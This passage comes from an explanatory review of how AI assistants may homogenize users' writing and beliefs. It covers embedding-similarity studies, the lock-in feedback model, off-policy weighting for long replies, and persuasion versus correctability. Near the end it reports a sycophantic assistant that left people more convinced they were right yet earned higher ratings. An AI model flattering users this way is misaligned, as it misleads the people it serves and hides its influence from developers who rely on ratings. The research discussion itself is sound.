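### Homogenization without a shared catalogue

Homogenization, exploration and supplier adaptation also carry over, but in altered form. Viewers become more alike by watching the same videos, but users of an assistant can receive the same ideas without ever reading the same sentence, so counting shared items would miss the similarity. Researchers convert each text into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and score how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the directions are identical.

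Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' messages and collected 50 replies from each model to each request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 1,250 replies to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two main clusters, one about a river and the other about a weaver.

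Replies to unrelated requests had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers to the same question should be more alike than that. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a matched baseline. A matched baseline would use answers from 50 people to the same request. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did.

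Training on approval could add to the problem. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of a smaller set of replies, and compared the average ratings with scores from reward models, which are used to score replies during training. People and models agreed less when the replies were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. A reward model may therefore consistently prefer one of several equally good answers, and training would make the others rarer. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the similarity they found, and suggest that shared training data may also contribute.

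People who write with a model can also produce more similar work. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, asked 38 writers for 300 essays. The writers wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with GPT-3 and a third with InstructGPT, a related model trained on human feedback. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between essays on the same topic was 0.1536 for people writing alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was significant, although each model supplied about a third of the text in its essays. The text that people wrote themselves was unaffected, so the increase came from the text the model contributed.

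A model can make each story better while making the collection less varied. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. One group could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, another could ask for up to five, and a third wrote unaided. Evaluators rated the stories in the five-idea group 8.1% more novel than unaided stories, and less creative writers benefited most. But access to one idea raised a story's similarity to the rest of its group by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, or 10.7% of the range among unaided stories. Access to five raised it by 0.72 points, or 8.9% of that range. Fleder and Hosanagar described the same kind of trade-off for recommenders.

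In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) argue that such experiments may exaggerate how much AI assistance makes people's writing more similar. Participants often had little reason to write something distinctive, and most could use the model in only one way. In two experiments with 200 and 400 people, Jo and Raghavan let participants converse freely with GPT-5 mini and rewarded half of them for originality. AI-assisted texts were still significantly more similar than unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons. But the model's first full drafts were, on average, 43% more similar than the texts people submitted. In the larger experiment, rewarding originality made assisted texts more varied on six of seven measures, but still less varied than texts written without AI.

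The loss of variety also depends on who comes up with the ideas. In an experiment with metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that the loss was concentrated where AI supplied the ideas. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories through a chain of planning, writing, reviewing and revising. When a person did the planning and AI did the rest, variety increased without a loss of creativity, and the variety lasted through the later AI stages. The study had only about two dozen chains of each kind, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

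The model stayed fixed in all these experiments. They show that a common source can make people's work more alike, but they don't test whether a model that learns from that work narrows it further.

### A loop between models and beliefs

Such a loop could affect beliefs as well as writing style. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that if a model learns opinions from its users and repeats them back, people may mistake their own views for independent confirmation. A population could then become confident in a false belief and stop responding to evidence.

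Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same number. The people keep making new measurements with random errors. They report their current estimates and confidence to the AI, which combines the reports and sends back the result. Each person treats the result as new evidence even though it includes their own report, so they count the same measurements twice.

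Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. One trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 people, the factor reaches the threshold of 1 when both weights are 0.1. If both weights are 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so recycled evidence fades with each trip and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the right answer. Raising both weights to 0.2 makes the factor 4, and recycled evidence quickly outweighs anything people measure.

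This result is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem counts any value other than the exact truth as false. If the first reports of 100 people with independent errors dominated the result, the group would typically be off by about a tenth of one person's error. People would then be far too confident in an estimate that might be close to the truth. The threshold also depends on how the AI combines reports. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. If the AI did the same and set λ₁ to 1/(N − 1), the factor would be λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

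Qiu and colleagues also used the language model GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people with views on four controversial topics from a Reddit forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, that summarized the group's opinions. They received no new evidence from outside. On every topic, the group converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average opinion rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Repeating an average wouldn't produce that shift, so the model's own leanings may have caused it.

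Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages about morality, politics and religion, and checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a newer version of GPT. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. But over the whole period, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six versions of the analysis suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two were statistically significant.

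The variety of topics people write about doesn't measure the variety of their beliefs. A new version of an assistant could also prompt different follow-up messages by writing different replies, even if it learned nothing from its users' opinions. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they can't rule out other causes that change over time.

Hicke and Tomlinson give further reasons for caution. They found that WildChat contains unusually many expert users and many requests that look automated, although Qiu and colleagues had removed 97,809 conversations that appeared to come from templates. The Copilot results also show that newcomers can change a population's behaviour while individuals stay much the same. Following the same people over time guards against mistaking a change in who is using an assistant for a change in its users' behaviour, but the evidence for lock-in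 is weakest in analyses that do this. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomized experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies, much as Piccardi and colleagues altered people's feeds.

If the loop exists, it could affect more people at once than a recommender's would. Qiu and colleagues point out that recommenders adapt to individuals, while developers mostly train a language model to suit all its users together. Personalizing the model would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, and under their theorem lock-in can occur in a group of any size.

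### Exploration and suppliers

An assistant already makes random choices when it samples each token, but results from Jiang and colleagues suggest that sampling varies the wording more than the ideas. Even when they doubled the randomness setting and used a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61% of pairs of replies had a similarity above 0.8. To explore as Su and colleagues did with new videos, a developer would have to deliberately try different kinds of reply, such as answering at once or asking a question first.

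Exploration also has different benefits and risks for assistants. A video that does well in its trial can go on to reach millions of people, but a good reply usually suits only the conversation it was written for. The developer learns which kind of reply works, but the lesson may not apply elsewhere. Failed trials can also do more harm. An unappealing clip wastes a few seconds, while an untested way of answering someone in a crisis could seriously hurt them. Developers should therefore explore only among replies they would be willing to have the assistant give anyway.

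Assistants have suppliers too, although nobody uploads replies. When an assistant searches the web, page owners have a reason to write what it is likely to use, just as publishers wrote for Facebook's ranking. This incentive is weaker for pages used only in training, since their authors may wait months for a new model and never learn whether it used their work. Users are also suppliers, because text they write with an assistant may be used to train a later one. Padmakumar and He warn that this could pass the loss of variety from one model to the next.

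### Lessons that don't carry over

Popular items in a fixed catalogue can become more popular because each item builds up a record. In the earlier example, the greedy site kept showing item A because A had clicks and B had none. A newly written reply has no such record. Training can still make a common idea, such as time as a river, more common, but measures like the Gini coefficient of sales and remedies like reserved slots for new items have no direct equivalent for newly written replies. They do apply when an assistant chooses from a list, for example when it recommends products.

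Propensity weighting, as Microsoft and YouTube used it for single choices, also fails for long replies. The formula is still correct, but the weights become unusable. Suppose a new model gives each of the 500 tokens in an old reply a probability 1% higher than the old model did. The weight for the whole reply is the product of 500 ratios:

1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145

If the new model gives each token of one 500-token reply a probability 1% higher than the old model did, that reply's weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. If it gives each token of another 500-token reply a probability 1% lower, that reply's weight is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. Engineers would then count the first reply about 22,000 times as heavily as the second, although the two models almost agree on every token. YouTube's engineers capped the weight of a single video at about 20.

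In practice, some ratios will be above 1 and others below it, so they will partly cancel, but not enough if they vary widely. Suppose they vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average squared weight is then (1 + 0.1²)⁵⁰⁰, which is again about 145. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of old replies by this figure gives the equivalent number of new ones, so a log of 14,500 old replies would be only about as informative as 100 new ones. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance grows exponentially with the length of the text. For long records of an agent's work, the weights can span several orders of magnitude, according to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026).

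Developers therefore usually weight each token by its own ratio, a practice that *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes as standard. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise, which multiplies the ratios only up to the token in question. With the 1% difference above, the three methods give these weights:

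| Position in the reply | Token's own ratio | Product up to that token | Product for the whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 145 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 2.7 | 145 |
| 500 | 1.01 | 145 | 145 |

Using only the token's own ratio keeps the weights small but leaves an error. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that this ratio corrects for the choice of each token but not for the preceding text, which came from the old model. The new model might never have produced that text. In a conversation, the preceding text also includes the user's answers to the old model. The error grows with the total difference between the two models over the whole sequence.

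These methods can help when the new model is close to the old one, but they can't reliably estimate how a very different assistant would have handled last year's conversations. Developers would do better to randomize one simple decision and log its probability. If an assistant asks a question first in a random half of suitable conversations and answers at once in the other half, no weight can exceed 2. Developers can then use the log to estimate how a different mix of the two would have performed, though not to evaluate other changes.

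### More persuasive or easier to correct?

Assistants are likely to influence people more than feeds do. A feed chooses among existing messages, while an assistant writes the message itself, can adapt it to what the person has revealed and can answer objections. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues on a site resembling YouTube, slanted recommendations changed some of people's viewing choices but had little effect on their political opinions. Qiu and colleagues cite several studies in which chatbots influenced people's opinions, and argue that users often see language models as objective third parties.

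Assistants may also be easier to control than recommender systems. People rarely tell a video app what they want from it, but someone who asks an assistant for a flight to Oslo on Friday has given it a clear goal and can complain if it books Saturday. Developers can also write down how an assistant should behave and check its replies against those rules. Jin and colleagues found some evidence that models can learn from verbal corrections. They trained a model on conversations in which simulated users pointed out where a mathematical solution went wrong, without giving the answer. The model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

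The two arguments mostly apply to different conversations. Corrections work best when the goal is clear and the user can see the mistake, as with the flight to Oslo. They offer much less protection when someone asks for advice about a quarrel, where the goal is vague and a persuasive reply may be the one they like best. The sycophantic assistant that Cheng and colleagues tested, for example, left people more convinced that they were right than the critical assistant did, yet earned higher ratings. A developer that relied on users to object would hear few complaints about that influence, and training on users' ratings would reinforce it.

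Developers could therefore retrain every few hours on tasks whose results they can check, but keep personal advice out of live training until they have followed its effects on users for several months.
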